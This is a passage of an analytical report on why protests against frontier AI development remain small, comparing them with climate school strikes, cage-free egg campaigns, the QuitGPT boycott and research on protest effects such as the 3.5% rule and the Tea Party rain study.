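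The companies' pauses could have kept people at home by suggesting that somebody was already dealing with the problem. They could also have drawn people out, since a company seldom stops profitable work unless the danger is real. PauseAI's sign-ups peaked in September, after OpenAI's first pause, so the announcement did not calm the people most inclined to volunteer, though it may have calmed others. Researchers could test this by telling one randomly chosen group about the break-in and another about both the break-in and the pause, then comparing how many in each signed a real petition. A rise in turnout when OpenAI resumed training would also suggest that the pause had kept people away.

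Lack of time is a weaker explanation than it seems. Anti-nuclear campaigners organised a large march in Washington in less than six weeks in 1979, while AI campaigners had about four months between the break-in and the November marches. But the anti-nuclear campaigners began with groups that could already organise a rally of thousands. In its record week, PauseAI gained an average of only 40 volunteers in each of the 17 countries where it has groups. If one in ten of them joined the next march, that would add an average of four marchers per country, too few for reporters to notice.

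If the campaigners mainly need time, their Saturday marches should grow during 2027 even without another shock, as the autumn's volunteers learn to recruit others. If the San Francisco marches stay at about 150 people, the critic who doubted that stagnant movements recover will have a stronger case. The next serious incident would better test whether keeping small groups going was worthwhile. If it was, turnout should rise more in cities that already had an active group than in similar cities without one. Researchers would need to account for how worried people in each city were beforehand, because campaigners tend to start groups where they already have sympathisers.

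## Comparison with climate campaigns

Climate change has many of the features that supposedly keep people from marching against AI. Carbon dioxide is invisible, the damage builds up over decades and affects the whole world, and one more marcher makes almost no difference. Yet climate campaigners have organised some of the largest protests on record. Supporters of a pause in AI development find this encouraging, because climate protests were also small for many years.

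### From Earth Day to the school strikes

The first Earth Day, on 22 April 1970, was about pollution and the natural world in general. *Every Day is Earth Day* (Hungerman and Moorthy, 2021) reports that between 20 and 25 million people took part, about one American in ten. Many picked up litter, planted trees or listened to talks, so the figure is not comparable with the turnout at a march. A central committee sent out materials and left each community to plan its own day. About 2,000 colleges and 10,000 high schools joined in. The organisers meant it to happen once, and Americans did not widely mark Earth Day again until 1990.

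In June 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told a US Senate committee that global warming had begun. His testimony made headlines, but no mass movement followed. Environmental groups went to the yearly United Nations climate summits from 1995, at first in modest numbers (*New kids on the block*, de Moor, De Vydt and colleagues, 2020). Up to 100,000 people demonstrated at the Copenhagen summit in 2009. By then the evidence was stronger, Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* had reached a wide audience, and groups that used to campaign against global trade bodies had taken up the issue. Campaigners had called the summit a "now-or-never" opportunity, and many of them stopped protesting when it produced only a weak accord.

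On 20 August 2018 Greta Thunberg, a 15-year-old Swede, skipped school to sit alone outside her country's parliament. Her protest grew into Fridays for Future, a worldwide campaign of school strikes. *Protest for a future* (Wahlström, Kocyba et al.) reports a survey of strikers in 13 European cities in March 2019, and *Protest for a future II* (de Moor, Uba et al.) reports one in 19 cities around the world that September.

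| Date | Protest | Turnout and who counted |
|---|---|---|
| 22 Apr 1970 | Earth Day, United States | 20 to 25 million, including clean-ups and lessons (Hungerman and Moorthy) |
| Dec 2009 | Copenhagen climate summit | Up to 100,000 (de Moor and colleagues) |
| 21 Sep 2014 | People's Climate March, New York | 311,000, later raised to 400,000 (organisers) |
| 20 Aug 2018 | Thunberg's first strike, Stockholm | One |
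| Autumn 2018 to early Mar 2019 | Weekly strikes, Stockholm | At most a couple of hundred (an organiser) |
| 15 Mar 2019 | First global strike | About 1 million (de Moor and colleagues); more than 1.6 million during March (Wahlström and colleagues) |
| 20–27 Sep 2019 | Third global strike | About 6 million (de Moor and colleagues); a reported 7.6 million (de Moor and colleagues) |

The worldwide totals for 2019 come largely from organisers' counts, and people who went to two events in September may have been counted twice. In Malmö, researchers estimated 1,500 marchers that month, while organisers claimed 2,500. But even if organisers everywhere exaggerated by the same proportion, the September total would be more than four million.

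### What made the strikes grow

The two surveys are good evidence of how strikers came to take part, but weaker evidence of why the movement grew, because they did not include pupils who stayed in class.

The school climate strikes were held every Friday. A pupil who missed one could go the next week, and sympathisers in other countries knew when to hold their own. This let organisers turn a few chosen Fridays into global events. AI campaigns have no regular date like this. Stop the AI Race planned daily protests outside Anthropic in July 2026, but people elsewhere could not easily join them. The marches in about 20 cities on 14 November came closer, but they were planned for a single date.

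A school strike was also easy to copy. One pupil with a placard could start one without money or a permit, and skipping school attracted news coverage. Some authorities removed even the small risk of punishment. New York excused 1.1 million pupils from school for the strike of 20 September 2019, according to *Listen and help us* (Parker, 2019). A few AI protesters have tried hunger strikes, which spread from the San Francisco Bay Area to Britain and India, according to Transformer, but hardly anyone is willing to join them. Irreplaceable, which climate activists helped to found, copied the school strike much more directly with its October 2026 walkout, which drew about two dozen people in San Francisco. School strikes had not always led to a movement for climate activists either. Students in several countries held one on the first day of the Paris summit in 2015, but no lasting campaign came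 of it.

Schools probably mattered most, because they bring hundreds of people of the same age together every weekday, and an invitation can reach all of them within a morning. Wahlström and colleagues found that, of the pupils who were personally invited to the March strike, 70% were invited by a friend and half by a schoolmate. Nearly three-quarters of all the pupils had asked somebody else to come, and fewer than 3% went alone. In Stockholm, some school classes announced that they would walk to the rally together, and others joined them, which led to an unplanned march.

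AI campaigners have no network of that kind. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, but employees who walk out may lose their jobs, while pupils usually risk only a detention. Universities look like a more promising place to organize, because opinion of AI has worsened fastest among Americans under 30, many of whom are about to look for their first job.

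Established environmental groups did little to recruit the first pupils. Only about 10% of pupils at the March strike belonged to or gave money to such a group, compared with 35% of adults. The groups helped more in September, when the organisers worked with partner organisations and asked adults to join. The main Stockholm march grew from 3,000–5,000 people in March to 40,000–50,000 in September, by the researchers' estimates. Pupils made up about half of the Stockholm crowd in March, but only about a tenth of those surveyed in three Swedish cities in September. The surveys missed some younger marchers, but adults must still account for most of the growth. AI campaigns also have partner organisations, with Irreplaceable's including a nurses' union and the Sunrise Movement, but they lack an initial crowd like the pupils for adults to join.

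In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, reported that keeping warming to 1.5°C would require carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030. Newspapers turned this into "12 years" to save the planet. Thunberg had started striking seven weeks earlier, but the report gave later strikers a deadline with scientific authority. The nearest AI equivalent is the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, which describes disagreements among experts and sets no deadline. AI campaigners instead take their dates from individuals such as Jacob Coxon, who warned about the end of the decade. Deadlines can also harm a campaign. If AI campaigners tell people that 2027 is the last chance and 2028 arrives without a disaster, some supporters may leave, as climate supporters did after Copenhagen.

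Extreme weather may have helped too. Sweden had exceptional heat and its worst wildfires in modern times in the weeks before Thunberg's first strike. But a heatwave killed tens of thousands of Europeans in 2003 without leading to mass protests, so weather alone cannot explain the timing. The AI incidents of 2026 were much harder to picture than wildfires.

The climate strikes had two further advantages that had little to do with organisation. Thunberg was famous, and 45% of the pupils surveyed in March said she had influenced their decision to strike. No AI protester is nearly as well known. Her movement also made a vague demand, that politicians "listen to the science". De Moor and colleagues think this made it easy for many people to join, but doubt that it could sustain the movement for long. AI groups make more specific demands, which should make success easier to recognise but may put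 off people who want a different rule.

### Turnout after 2019

The Covid-19 lockdowns of 2020 ended the mass strikes, which never regained their earlier size. In Germany, where the movement was strongest, organisers counted 1.4 million people on 20 September 2019, 620,000 in September 2021 and 280,000 in September 2022. According to Social Europe, more radical groups then took most of the press attention. Nobody knows how long the strikes would have lasted without the pandemic, but turnout was still falling after most restrictions had ended.

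The climate strikers did not get most of what they wanted either. RIFS (2022), a sustainability research institute in Potsdam, credits them with building in months what older activists had failed to build in decades. But it concludes that even millions of protesters could not win meaningful political concessions, and emissions kept rising.

### Effects on opinion, votes and law

Concern about the environment in Germany rose with the Fridays for Future strikes. The share of people who named it among the most pressing political issues averaged around 4% from 2000 to 2018, then rose from about 10% to almost 60% during 2019 (Fabel, Flückiger and colleagues, 2024, *The relationship between the youth-led "Fridays for Future" climate movement and voting*). This is only a correlation. The strikes may have raised concern, growing concern may have brought out more strikers, or dry summers may have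 done both.

Fabel and colleagues examined whether the strikes won votes for the German Greens. They used mobile phone movements on the days of nearly 4,000 protests to estimate how many people from each county had taken part, then compared this with the change in the Greens' vote since the previous election. The Greens gained more in counties where more residents had protested, but support for the party might have been rising faster there anyway.

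To separate cause from correlation, the researchers used the weather on 15 March 2019, the day of the first global strike. Rain kept some people at home, and people who missed the first strike were less likely to go to later ones. Rain that day should not otherwise change how a county votes months or years later, so if the Greens did worse where it had rained unexpectedly, the smaller protests were probably the reason. The table shows the estimated gain in the Greens' vote when a county's protest participation rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much counties typically differ from the average.

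| Method | Gain in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing counties (correlation) | 0.76 | 0.53 to 0.99 |
| Rain, allowing for similarities between nearby counties | 0.43 | 0.01 to 0.85 |
| Rain, standard method | 2.34 | −0.15 to 4.83 |

Fabel and colleagues prefer the middle estimate because rain and voting both follow regional patterns that can bias the standard method. Their reason is sound, but the interval only just excludes zero and the two rain estimates are far apart, so the causal evidence is suggestive. If it is right, the effect was modest. The ifo Institute, where several of the researchers work, attributes about 7% of the Greens' gains between 2019 and 2021 to the protests, or 0.45 of 6.3 percentage points.

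The strikers seem to have influenced their parents. Where protests were larger, more people with children under 18 at home said they would switch to the Greens, while people without children showed no significant change. Local newspapers also published more about climate change, and Green politicians posted about it more often. Germany's electoral system helped because it turns a small party's extra votes into extra seats. American and British voters who changed their minds about AI would have no comparable party to vote for.

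A single day of action can apparently have effects that last a decade or more. Hungerman and Moorthy also used rain, this time on Earth Day in 1970. Ten to twenty years later, people in places where it had rained were less supportive of environmental spending, especially if they had been under 20 at the time. Those places also had more carbon monoxide in the air. As a check, rain on other days that April generally made no difference. The effect on attitudes was small. Earth Day also included local clean-ups and lessons, which a march does not, so the result supports organising in schools more than marching.

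The effects of climate campaigns on law are harder to establish. Historians give Earth Day partial credit for the American environmental laws of the early 1970s, but Congress was already working on pollution. The Loop's *Five years of Fridays for Future* mentions that Germany's constitutional court ruled in 2021 that the government's climate policies were insufficient. The ruling came after the strikes, but that does not prove the strikes influenced the judges. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 followed a Friends of the Earth campaign for that specific law, a decade before Thunberg's first strike.

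### Where the comparison fails

Thunberg could tell politicians to listen to the science because climate scientists had agreed for decades that human activity was warming the planet. In the March 2019 survey, about 79% of strikers thought governments must act on what climate scientists say even if most people are opposed. An AI campaigner who made the same demand would have to explain which scientists she meant. Hinton and Bengio fear extinction, other leading researchers think the danger is remote, and no measurement comparable to a temperature record can resolve the disagreement.

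People were also already suffering from climate change. An opinion article in The Korea Times (2026) put heatwave deaths in Europe in summer 2025 at 24,400 and blamed global warming for two-thirds of them. People have lost jobs to AI, and families have blamed chatbots for suicides, but these harms are not early cases of extinction in the way a heatwave is an early case of a hotter climate. Someone can accept that these harms are real and still doubt that AI will escape human control.

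Future harm can still motivate people who expect to live through it. Among the pupils in the March survey, 74% said they were protesting to defend their interests, compared with 60% of adults. The loss of entry-level jobs would give young people a particular grievance against AI, but the risk of extinction does not, because it threatens every generation alike if it comes as soon as campaigners fear.

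AI campaigners also think they have much less time. More than 30 years passed between Hansen's testimony and the climate strikes of September 2019. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK takes hope from Britain's campaign against the slave trade, but Transformer points out that campaigners needed two decades to get the trade banned and about three more to get slavery abolished. If Coxon is right about the end of the decade, a movement that grew at either pace would be far too late.

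### The risk of party division

In the United States, support for climate policy became a mark of party loyalty, although environmental policy initially had support from both parties. A Democratic senator conceived Earth Day, a Republican congressman co-chaired it, and the Senate passed the Clean Air Act of 1970 with no votes against. By January 2020, a few months after the largest climate strikes, a Pew survey found that 78% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans wanted climate change to be a top priority for the president and Congress.

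An issue that divides the parties can still produce laws, but they may not last. Democrats passed the country's largest climate law in 2022 without any Republican votes, and Republicans repealed much of it in 2025. The United States has also withdrawn from the Paris climate agreement twice. Groups that want an AI treaty would in practice need support from both parties, because the US Senate can approve a treaty only with a two-thirds majority. A president could sign a weaker kind of agreement alone, but the next president could withdraw from it.

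Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, who used to work on environmental policy, told Transformer that his group must avoid the partisan divide over climate "at all costs". For now AI divides the parties much less than climate does. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice signed the same statement on superintelligence, and most Republicans and most Democrats oppose a data centre near their homes. That could change quickly if one party made a pause its policy, because many voters take their opinions on unfamiliar subjects from politicians they support. Technology investors are already spending on elections. Leading the Future, a network of political funds, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to back candidates who favour AI and oppose those who do not.

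Pause campaigns may struggle to grow without becoming partisan. Most of the organisations that can bring large numbers of people to an American protest, including unions, climate groups and Women's March, lean left. A march full of their members might persuade Republicans that a pause is a Democratic cause. Neutral language only partly guards against this. The climate school strikers presented themselves as nonpartisan, but the Greens in Germany still gained from the strikes. Campaigners could also invite churches, parents' groups and rural opponents of data centres, but such a broad coalition would be harder to unite behind one demand.

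### Is AI protest at an early stage?

When Joseph Miller called the London march "tiny compared to what comes next", he assumed that AI protest is at an early stage. The history of climate protest gives this some support. In early 2019 Stockholm's weekly strikes drew no more people than an AI march does now, and the organisers did not expect the growth that followed. A few days before the strike in March, one of them hoped for 1,000 people and expected fewer, but at least 3,000 came in the rain. In Gothenburg that September, organisers expected a few hundred people at the main march and got about 5,000.

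People remember Thunberg's Stockholm strike because it grew, so a fair comparison would include every campaign that had a few hundred marchers after three years. The school strikes also grew much faster, from one person to at least a million in seven months, while AI protests took almost three years to grow from a handful of people to about 300. If AI protest resembles any period of climate protest, it is the long one before Thunberg, which included large marches followed by collapse.

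The argument is also hard to refute, because its supporters can describe any small turnout as early. It becomes testable once they say how soon they expect growth. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of every 100 campaigns this size eventually become mass movements, and that each of those ten has a one-in-three chance of taking off in any given year. After three more years, only about three of the ten would not yet have taken off, so the chance that a campaign still without growth will become a mass movement would have fallen from 10% to about 3%. If the yearly chance of taking off were only one in 30, the figure would still be 9%. Supporters can therefore keep believing that a stagnant campaign is at an early stage only if they accept that this stage may last for decades, which is too long for campaigners who expect superintelligence by 2030.

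Other evidence could count sooner against the argument that AI marches are small because the movement is new. About 38% of the pupils at the March 2019 climate strikes had never been to a demonstration, compared with about 10% of people at a typical one. Organisers of AI marches could ask their marchers whether they had demonstrated before. If nearly all of them had, the groups would not be reaching new people. A rise in the salience of AI would be a better test. If AI became one of American voters' top five issues and marches still drew only a few hundred people, it would be very hard to attribute the small turnouts to the movement's newness.

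## Comparison with animal welfare campaigns

The climate strikes brought millions of people onto the streets and won few of the concessions the strikers wanted. Animal welfare marches are much smaller, but over the past decade campaigners have persuaded thousands of food companies to promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and almost half of American hens now live outside cages. Campaigners won most of those promises in meetings with the companies, which makes their method attractive to the movement against frontier AI development, which can muster only a few hundred marchers.

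### The largest marches

The largest animal-rights march on record was the Animal Parade in Tel Aviv on 9 September 2017, which drew 20,000 to 30,000 people, according to Guinness World Records' *Largest animal-rights march*. About 25 charities organised it, and the marchers wanted better treatment of farm animals, a ban on fur and wider veganism. ISRAEL21c, an Israeli news site, put a 1990 march in Washington at 25,000, so the Tel Aviv march may not have been larger.

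The activist group Surge started an annual animal rights march in London in 2016, which drew about 2,500 people. The Canary reported that more than 5,000 came the next year. Bugga's article *A Record-Breaking 12,000 Activists Took Part in London's Annual Animal Rights March*, published on a vegan advocacy site, reports that attendance then rose to 10,000 and 12,000, but it does not explain who counted.

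The Tel Aviv march was at least 50 times as large as the highest estimate for any AI march, but it was small compared with the number of Israelis who kept to a plant-based diet, which ISRAEL21c estimated at 400,000. Even if all the marchers came from that group, no more than about one in 13 of its members took part, although keeping to such a diet every day shows clear commitment to the cause.

### What people say, buy and vote for

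Far more people object to the way farmers keep animals than change what they eat. According to The Humane League's *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (2026), 85% of US adults find it unacceptable to confine hens in cages. The Humane League campaigns against cages, so it had an incentive to publicise a high figure. In a 2017 survey by the Sentience Institute, an American research group, 49% of adults supported a ban on factory farming, and 75% said they usually bought products from humanely treated animals. The institute estimates that about 99% of US farm animals live on factory farms, so most of those shoppers were probably mistaken or giving the answer that sounded kinder.

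Gallup found in 2023 that only 4% of Americans were vegetarian and 1% vegan. Buying different eggs is an easier way to act on an objection to cages than giving up meat, but most shoppers did not do that either. When the big corporate campaigns began, only about a tenth of American hens were cage-free, although supermarkets had stocked cage-free eggs for years. Restaurant customers seldom get to choose their eggs, which explains part of the low share but surely not all of it.

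On 6 November 2018, nearly 63% of California voters, more than seven million people, approved Proposition 12. That was more than 200 votes for every person on the largest animal rights march in history. The measure required farmers to house laying hens without cages by 2022, and it banned the sale in California of eggs from caged hens, wherever the farm was. Voters had already passed a weaker measure in 2008, Proposition 2, which Informa Markets' *Legal battles, consumer willingness to pay muddies US transition to cage-free production* calls the first state ballot measure that effectively banned battery cages. The US Supreme Court rejected the pork industry's challenge to Proposition 12 in 2023.

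Agricultural economists call this difference the vote-buy gap. A shopper who pays extra for cage-free eggs helps a few hens, while her neighbours keep buying cheaper eggs. When she votes for a ban, she agrees to pay more only if everyone else does, which removes the free-rider problem. Voting is also private and takes a few minutes. Some voters may not have realised that their eggs would cost more, so the result probably overstates how many would have accepted the higher price.

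Small AI marches are poor evidence of how people would vote on AI. But only about half of American states let citizens put a law on the ballot, and no state can order a pause in other countries. California's Proposition 12 affected farms in Iowa because egg producers wanted to keep selling there. A state could similarly ban the sale of AI models that had not passed outside safety tests, but that would not stop a company from training a model and using it only internally. Leading the Future, the network of political funds that backs AI-friendly candidates, would probably spend heavily against such a ban.

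### How a cage-free campaign works

A battery cage gives each hen less floor space than a sheet of letter paper. In a cage-free barn, she can walk, perch and lay in a nest, though she might never go outdoors. Many of the campaigners would like people to stop eating eggs altogether, so they were asking for much less than they wanted when they asked for cage-free barns.

Open Philanthropy's *Why Are the US Corporate Cage-Free Campaigns Succeeding?* describes how American animal welfare groups approached catering firms, then fast-food chains, then food manufacturers and finally grocers, so that competitive pressure could build within each industry. Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, paid for much of this work and is not a neutral judge of it. Concentration in the food industry also helped the campaigns, because a few executives could decide how millions of hens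 lived. The four largest American food retailers increased their share of the market from 13% to 33% after 1990, according to Open Philanthropy's *A Case Study on Corporate Campaigns for Farm Animal Welfare* (2025).

The groups also agreed that they would all ask companies to buy only cage-free eggs by a certain date. Until then, a company might hear different requests from several organisations. A company could accept or refuse the shared request, and outsiders could later check whether it had complied.

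Campaigners began by negotiating in private. In September 2016 Aaron Ross of The Humane League went to the headquarters of Carrefour, one of France's two largest retailers. Open Philanthropy's *How the Open Wing Alliance has helped free hundreds of millions* recounts that he politely warned that if Carrefour refused, protesters in chicken costumes would appear at its offices and shops, and advertisements would link its brand to cruelty. The threat was believable because L214, a respected French animal group, was ready to help. The two sides failed to agree on a deadline that day, but Carrefour made the pledge a few months later. Campaigners won the great majority of their pledges this way, without having to carry out the threat.

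If a company refused or would not meet with them, the groups organised petitions and protests outside shops, bought advertising around the company's headquarters and filed shareholder resolutions. In the hardest cases, they asked celebrities such as Brad Pitt to write to the company. Toridoll, a restaurant company based in Asia, ignored a request for a meeting but agreed to a timetable soon after a campaign started.

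After a company made its pledge, campaigners praised it in trade papers that its competitors read, and then approached those competitors. McDonald's pledged in September 2015 to go cage-free in North America, and Taco Bell and Wendy's followed within months. In France, the other leading retailers soon followed Carrefour.

The last step is to check that companies keep their word. In January 2026 the Open Wing Alliance (2026), an international coalition that The Humane League founded, published a list of "Rotten Eggs", nine restaurant businesses, including Krispy Kreme and Shake Shack, that had not reported meeting their 2025 deadlines. That October just over fifty advocates gathered in Bangkok to press ten international companies to keep their promises in Asia, according to Media OutReach Newswire's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a press release. The AI marches in London and San Francisco were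 several times larger, but the Bangkok protesters could cite ten written promises, each with a date.

### Pledges and hens

By August 2025, more than 2,750 companies had promised to go cage-free, according to Sarfas's Humane League article *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* (2025). Open Philanthropy put the number at over 3,400 that same month, presumably because it counted differently. By July 2025, companies had fulfilled 92% of the pledges due by the end of 2024, up from 89% a year earlier.

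That rate is high for voluntary promises, but it counts a small café chain and a supermarket giant as one company each. It also stops just before the hardest test, in 2025, when more than 1,000 commitments were due. Kroger, one of the largest American grocers, missed its deadline, according to Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*. Unilever has said it will end its commitment to use only cage-free eggs worldwide, and Kraft Heinz now promises cage-free eggs only in North America and Europe. The hotel group IHG reported that 99.2% of its US hotels met its commitment in 2025, compared with none in Greater China. Companies seem to keep these promises best where campaigners are strong and cage-free eggs are easy to buy.

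The share of American hens that are cage-free is a better measure than pledges. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) estimated that 148.8 million hens were cage-free at the start of July 2026. USDA's *Chickens and Eggs* (2026) put the number of hens laying eggs for eating at 312 million, which makes the cage-free share about 48%. The Iowa Egg Council's *Egg Industry Statistics* gives the same share for May. The table combines these figures with earlier ones from Informa Markets and Poultry Times, a trade paper.

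| Date | Share of US hens kept cage-free | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 12.9% | Informa Markets |
| End of 2021 | 24% | Informa Markets |
| February 2025 | 42.1% | Poultry Times |
| July 2026 | About 48% | Calculated from USDA figures |

Soon after the main American cage-free pledges, the Department of Agriculture estimated that they would affect about 225 million hens, not counting organic flocks. In July 2026, farmers had about 127 million non-organic cage-free hens, still only a little over half that number.

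Laws account for some of the increase. Poultry Times lists ten states with cage-free laws, and Informa Markets reports that bans on selling eggs from caged hens would cover nearly a quarter of Americans by 2026. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* warns that companies may make pledges because of such laws rather than campaigns. Open Philanthropy is confident that the American pledges would not have happened without the campaigners, but accepts that much of the later success may have been inevitable once the first companies had agreed. The laws and the pledges probably influenced each other. California's rules gave farmers a reason to build cage-free barns, which made it easier for companies elsewhere to promise to buy the eggs.

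### Would it work on AI companies?

Some people in AI safety have argued for copying these tactics, for example in *Corporate campaigns work*, a post on an online forum for effective altruists. Frontier AI has even fewer companies to target than the grocery trade. The leading ones have famous brands and compete for the same customers and staff, and a demand such as the conditional pause already takes the form of a pledge.

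Tyler Johnston worked in animal advocacy before he founded the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. His group chose Cognition, a fairly small AI company, as an early target. Johnston said the company was building high-risk systems, was far behind on safety and was too small to ignore a campaign. He compared this approach to animal groups persuading local restaurants to stop serving foie gras before they took on McDonald's. He acknowledged that AI campaigners have less time to build up to larger targets.

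Pause campaigns ask companies to give up much more than cage-free egg campaigns do. If a restaurant chain spends 4% of its budget on eggs and pays a quarter more for cage-free ones, its total costs rise by 1%, which it can pass on to customers. A developer that stops training new models can keep selling its old ones, but it gives up the products its investors are paying for. A Humane Society negotiator told Fortune (2015) that food companies trusted him because he understood they could do nothing that would "harm the business". A pause campaigner could not honestly give AI companies the same reassurance.

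The table compares a cage-free pledge with two things that campaigners might ask of an AI company.

| | Cage-free eggs | Outside safety tests before release | Conditional pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the company | A slightly dearer ingredient | Staff time and some delay | Its next generation of models |
| Effect if one company acts alone | Some hens leave their cages | Outsiders can find dangers in that company's models | None until its rivals stop too |
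| How outsiders can check | Farm audits and purchase records | Reports by the testers | Monitoring of chips and data centres, which governments have yet to set up |

Each cage-free pledge did some good by itself, so campaigners could win them one at a time and show supporters their progress. A conditional pause offers no such early victories. Food companies gained little by holding out, so rivalry pushed them to copy one another. Rivalry discourages AI companies from agreeing to a pause, because the last major developer to agree could gain a great deal by refusing.

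Cage-free campaigners also put most of their pressure on businesses that bought eggs, not on the farmers who owned the cages. Restaurants and supermarkets could change suppliers without rebuilding anything. American students got their universities to switch to cage-free eggs, and those efforts trained many of the activists who later ran the corporate campaigns. A similar AI campaign could ask banks, hospitals or universities to buy only from developers that accept outside safety tests. It could win safety tests more easily than a pause, since a hospital that uses AI has no obvious reason to want its supplier to stop improving its products.

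Smaller pledges like these fit the method much better than a pause does. They still need precise wording, because a company will readily promise to develop AI "responsibly", just as food companies readily say they care about animals. Cage-free campaigners could define a cage, but AI campaigners would have to specify who tests a model, what counts as failing and whether the company must then keep it off the market.

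An AI company may also fight back. OpenAI subpoenaed the Midas Project for information, as Johnston discussed on the Future of Life Institute's podcast. By contrast, Ross and the Carrefour executives now laugh together about their first meeting.

### The QuitGPT boycott

QuitGPT, which asks people to delete ChatGPT and boycott OpenAI, is the closest AI campaigners have come to a consumer campaign of this kind. It grew out of anger at OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports President Trump, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026). He gave another $25 million to Leading the Future. The boycott suddenly attracted far more attention after OpenAI agreed in late February 2026 to provide AI models for the Pentagon's classified network, soon after Anthropic had turned down a similar arrangement.

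QuitGPT claimed in early March that more than 2.5 million people had taken part in its boycott. Outlook Business' *‘Cancel ChatGPT' Movement* reported this as 2.5 million users pledging to quit, but FOX 13's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* explained that the total also included people who had only shared news of the boycott on social media. By June QuitGPT claimed 700,000 pledges to cancel, which is probably a better guide to its support. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in March, so even if everyone kept that pledge, OpenAI would lose fewer than one user in a thousand. Losing paying subscribers would reduce OpenAI's income more, but QuitGPT's totals do not separate them from free users.

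There is some independent evidence that people left ChatGPT. Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use, found that Americans uninstalled its mobile app almost four times as often on 28 February as the day before, according to Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026). Downloads of ChatGPT fell 13% that day and another 5% the next. Downloads of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, rose 51% on 28 February. Claude also overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's app chart.

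These percentages do not show how many people left, because a fourfold rise from a small number can still be small. Sensor Tower's figures also cover only one weekend, and some people may have reinstalled the app later. ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash* reported that ChatGPT still had about 250 million daily mobile users afterwards. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on the same day as the spike, and SlashGear's *Cries To 'Cancel ChatGPT' Grow Over Recent Department Of Defense Deal* interpreted the uninstalls as opposition to the war. Anger about the war would be hard to separate from anger about the contract, since both concerned the same military.

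According to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement. He said the company would amend the contract, which it kept, and that the Pentagon would not use OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. The boycott may have contributed to the change, but OpenAI was facing criticism from many directions that weekend. Changing a few words in a contract is also the sort of concession the cage-free campaigners looked for, because OpenAI could do it easily.

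QuitGPT was easy to join because people could switch to another chatbot in minutes, but for the same reason it did little for a pause. Many of those who left ChatGPT apparently went to Claude, which gave more business to Anthropic, another frontier developer. Dada reported that QuitGPT members joined the march in San Francisco three weeks later. The march began outside Anthropic's headquarters.

The boycotters' grievances included surveillance, political donations and immigration authorities' use of OpenAI's technology, so OpenAI could not have satisfied them with one promise. By June, *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) was describing a youth-led campaign against the company's power and ambitions in general. Ross could tell Carrefour exactly what it had to do to keep the protesters away from its shops. To use its boycott in the same way, QuitGPT would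 need to tell OpenAI what would end it, then make the same demand of Anthropic and Google before its supporters got used to their new chatbots.

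## What small and disruptive protests achieve

Cage-free campaigners won most of their pledges without a crowd, so a movement can succeed with small protests. AI campaigners disagree about how much the size of a protest matters. Some are trying to build up to a march of a million people. Others have tried tactics that need only one or two people, such as fasting outside a company's offices or chaining its doors shut.

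### The 3.5% rule

Campaigners who want a turnout target often cite the 3.5% rule, the claim that no government has survived after 3.5% of its population took part in a single protest against it. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth popularised the figure in a 2013 talk. In Britain, 3.5% is about 2.4 million people, or 8,000 times the turnout at the London march of February 2026. In the United States, it is about 12 million.

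The rule comes from a study of 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. All of them had goals such as overthrowing a government or winning independence, according to the Commons Library, an online collection of resources for activists. Chenoweth and Maria Stephan counted a campaign as a success only if all its goals were met within a year of its peak and it had clearly contributed to that result.

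Large crowds can bring down a government partly by disrupting the economy and partly by convincing powerful people to change sides. A ruler whose soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd may have to flee the same night. For AI companies, the nearest equivalent would be their own researchers refusing to train the next model. A few hundred key employees could do that, however few people were protesting outside.

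The 3.5% figure is not reliable even for revolutions. Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, calls it a description of past campaigns and warns that reaching it does not guarantee success. Bahrain's 2011–2014 movement failed even though more than 6% of the population joined it. Most successful nonviolent mass movements never reached 3.5%. Movements may also grow partly because they are already succeeding, since people join more readily once a government looks weak.

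None of the campaigns behind the 3.5% rule was aiming for that figure, since nobody had yet proposed the rule. A movement that gathered enough people for one day might still lack the organisation and broad support that earlier movements needed to grow that large. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, an article by Chenoweth, reports that nonviolent campaigns were becoming less effective even before the pandemic, although they were more popular than ever.

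The Dutch peace movement passed the 3.5% threshold in a protest over policy when it marched against cruise missiles in 1983, but the government still agreed to take them two years later. The missiles never arrived, because the United States and the Soviet Union banned that class of weapon in 1987. The marches may have contributed to that treaty.

### Rain and the Tea Party

Additional protesters can still make a difference when protests are much smaller. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) tested this on the Tea Party, a conservative American movement that held rallies nationwide on 15 April 2009, the deadline for filing tax returns. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people took part. The researchers used rainfall to separate cause from correlation, as did the later study of Germany's climate strikes.

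They compared counties that had been equally likely to get rain that day, only some of which did. The rainy and dry counties had voted similarly in the past. Rain cut attendance by about half. The table shows how places where it stayed dry differed from those where it rained.

| Outcome | Difference where it stayed dry |
|---|---|
| Local Tea Party organisers, 2010 | About 13% more |
| Attendance at the next year's rallies | Roughly double |
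| Votes for Republicans in the 2010 House elections | About 7% more |
| Voting record of the local member of Congress, 2010 | About one more conservative vote, out of 24 |
| Chance that a Democratic member of Congress retired | 9.4 percentage points higher |

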